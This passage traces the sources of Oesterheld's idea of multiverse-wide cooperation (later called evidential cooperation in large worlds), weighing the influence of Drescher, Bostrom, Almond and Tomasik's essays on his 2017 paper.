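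The theory of cooperation without contact came from other sources. Hofstadter supplied the basic argument, and the philosopher John Leslie applied similar reasoning to everyday life in 1991. Leslie thought it might already influence voters who ask themselves what would happen if everyone in their party stayed in bed. The most important source was Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*, which Oesterheld credits with strongly influencing his chapter on superrationality. Drescher had already argued that this kind of cooperation doesn't require the people we help to repay us. He also discussed the Everett interpretation, but didn't connect it to this kind of cooperation.

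Others came close to making that connection. In 2014 Bostrom suggested that building an AI willing to trade with other civilisations might make them more likely to do the same. Paul Almond, a writer on decision theory, had also discussed how we might use correlations with other civilisations. Oesterheld describes such remarks as brief or limited to particular applications. He mentions Drescher, Bostrom and Almond in his survey of related work, but none of Tomasik's essays on compromise.

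*Reasons to Be Nice* seems to anticipate Oesterheld most clearly only because he wrote its section on superrationality, which cites *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017). The repost on the Effective Altruism Forum is dated January 2014 but reproduces the revised contents, so it isn't evidence of what the original essay contained.

The essays therefore probably did more to prepare Oesterheld's readers than to supply his argument. People at the institute already believed that rivals could gain by serving each other's values, and that a small group should look for ways to do so with little sacrifice, so he could concentrate on showing that such gains might be possible without contact. But Tomasik's original eight reasons for being nice don't imply that a choice matters because of what it reveals about strangers who can never learn of it. A reader could accept all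 eight and still reject Oesterheld's paper, and someone who had read only Drescher and some cosmology could have reached its main conclusion.

Researchers later renamed the idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds", and the institute's current website lists Oesterheld's paper under decision theory.
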